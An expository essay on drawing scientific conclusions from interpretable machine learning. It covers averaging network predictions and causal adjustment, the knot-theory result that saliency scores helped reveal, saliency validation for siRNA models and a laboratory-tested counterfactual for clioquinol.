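*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) sets out when people can learn about a phenomenon by explaining a model. A neural network's individual weights, unlike those of a simple linear formula, usually have no meaning of their own, so the paper treats the whole network as representing something.

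One way to find out what a network represents is to ask what the best possible network would compute. If training penalizes squared errors, the best network predicts the average outcome for people with the same features. A well-trained network approximates this average, so scientists can use it to answer any question they could settle with these averages and information about how common the features are.

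In their example, a researcher called Laura wants to know how the maths grades of pupils in Portugal vary with their grades in Portuguese. Both run from 0 to 20. Her network predicts maths grades from everything she knows about the pupils, including their age and their parents' education. She takes the predictions for all pupils with a certain Portuguese grade and averages them, which is justified because

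$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[m(X) \mid X_p\bigr]$$

Here *Y* is the maths grade, $X_p$ the Portuguese grade, *X* all the information about a pupil and *m* the best possible network. Laura then has to estimate the error in her answer, since her network isn't the best possible one and she has data on a limited number of pupils. She can be confident about Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, but not about lower or higher ones, which few pupils received. Even this confidence depends on the untestable assumption that training would produce the best network on average.

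Laura could have answered this question by averaging the pupils' actual maths grades. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model when outcomes are hard to measure or have not happened yet, because the model can fill in the missing outcomes.

Their account is compatible with that of Oh and Jin, who don't count merely predictive regularities as structure. An accurate model and a suitable explanation can therefore be enough to learn something about the world, but only if the data come from the right population. Laterality markers were correlated with COVID-19 in the training radiographs, but it was a mistake to expect the same correlation in radiographs of patients elsewhere.

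The explanation also has to use realistic cases. LIME and Shapley values often rely on altered inputs that combine features in ways that never occur. Freiesleben and colleagues think this is acceptable for checking what a model does, but not for drawing statistical conclusions about a population.

Laura can't learn from statistical conclusions whether extra lessons in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths, and the charity can't learn from them whether to pay off debts. But there are exceptions, and one applies to the 200 borrowers if the lender also records what kind of work they do. Suppose its network learns the true default rates of 35% for people with irregular work and 5% for people with regular work, whatever their debts. There are two ways to average its predictions.

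| How to average the network's predictions | Large debts | Small debts |
|---|---|---|
| Over the people who actually have debts of this size | 29% | 11% |
| Over all 200 borrowers, after changing everyone's debts to this size | 20% | 20% |

The first row gives the default rates in the lender's records, while the second keeps the mix of work the same. Half of the borrowers have irregular work, so the average is (35% + 5%) ÷ 2 = 20% in both columns. If the kind of work influences both debt and default, and nothing else does, the second row shows the effect of changing people's debts, which is none. In symbols, the calculation is

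$$P(\text{default} \mid \text{do}(d)) = \sum_w P(\text{default} \mid d, w)\,P(w)$$

where do(*d*) means setting everyone's debt to *d*, and *w* is the kind of work.

But suppose that debt comes first and causes people to lose their regular jobs, perhaps because employers check credit records. Paying off the debts would then let more people keep regular work, and the first row would be the better guide, provided nothing else influences both debt and default. The network and its predictions are identical in both situations, so somebody has to find out which came first, for example by asking borrowers when they took on their debts. Once they know, they can learn the size of the effect from the network, although nobody assumed it in advance.

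### From a saliency score to a theorem

In mathematics, researchers can sometimes settle a hypothesis drawn from a network by proving it. Davies, Veličković and colleagues did this for knots in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021). A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe knots by their *invariants*, quantities that stay the same under any bending that doesn't cut the loop. Some invariants, such as a whole number called the *signature*, come from algebra. Others, such as volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Mathematicians hadn't known of any connection between this geometry and the signature.

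The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from many geometric invariants, and its accuracy suggested a connection between them. They then calculated a saliency score for each invariant. Three invariants had notably high scores, and all three describe the region immediately around the knot. A second network given only these three was almost as accurate, which is good evidence that they contained nearly all the relevant information.

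The saliency scores didn't show how to combine the three numbers. The mathematicians worked this out themselves and defined a new quantity, the *natural slope* of a knot *K*:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \text{Re}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)$$

The three numbers are λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature. For one knot with 12 crossings, λ is about 27.7 and μ about −1.28 + 0.51*i*, which gives a slope of −18.6. The knot's signature is −8, and twice that is −16.

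The researchers first conjectured that the slope and twice the signature differ by at most a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. This was false, although several large datasets supported it. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains how to construct exceptions by repeatedly twisting three strands of a knot. If the strands run in the same direction, each full twist changes the slope by about 9 and twice the signature by about 8, so 100 twists move the two about 100 apart, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

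They then proved a corrected version:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}$$

Here σ is the signature, vol the volume and *c* a constant. The new quantity, inj, measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. When that space is very narrow, the formula allows a larger difference.

The false conjecture resembles the radiograph network that relies on positioning. The conjecture held in all the data the researchers had collected, and they could refute it only by deliberately constructing a counterexample. The proof of the corrected version constructs a surface with the knot as its edge and uses an older theorem to calculate the signature from that surface. It doesn't refer to the network, so a reader can understand why slope and signature are related without knowing that a network led to the conjecture.

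Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because the researchers could calculate as many examples as they liked, and a proof covers every knot the theorem applies to, including those nobody has examined.

### Testing a hypothesis in the laboratory

Scientists in other fields usually need an experiment. The National University of Singapore's *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (2026) describes a proposed procedure in which researchers identify what drove a prediction, turn it into a hypothesis and test it by experiment or simulation.

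Researchers can also check the explanation before running an experiment. *Validating Interpretability in siRNA Efficacy Prediction* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) examines models that predict how well short RNA molecules will silence a gene. Scientists increasingly use saliency maps of these models to redesign the molecules, but rarely validate the maps first. The paper proposes testing whether changes at the highlighted positions alter the model's output more than comparable changes elsewhere. It also describes a failure called "faithful-but-wrong", in which a map passes this test but the model predicts badly on other datasets. The test can save a laboratory from making useless molecules, but it examines only the model, so it can't confirm a hypothesis about how the molecules work.

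In drug discovery, some researchers did test a hypothesis from an explanation in the laboratory. Certain molecules clump together in tests, which can make them look like promising drugs when they aren't. According to Drug Discovery News' *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, researchers used a network that recognizes such molecules to generate a counterfactual for one of them, clioquinol. This was a closely related molecule that the network predicted would not clump. Chemists made it, and it did not clump.

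This result is about the world as well as the network, because the chemists changed the molecule itself, not just a description of it. It confirms one what-if claim about clioquinol, but not the mechanism that makes clioquinol clump. If most close relatives of clioquinol don't clump anyway, almost any suggestion would have succeeded, and the result would be weak evidence for the network's general pattern. A more demanding experiment would include relatives that the network predicts will clump, and especially molecules for which its predictions differ from an experienced chemist's.
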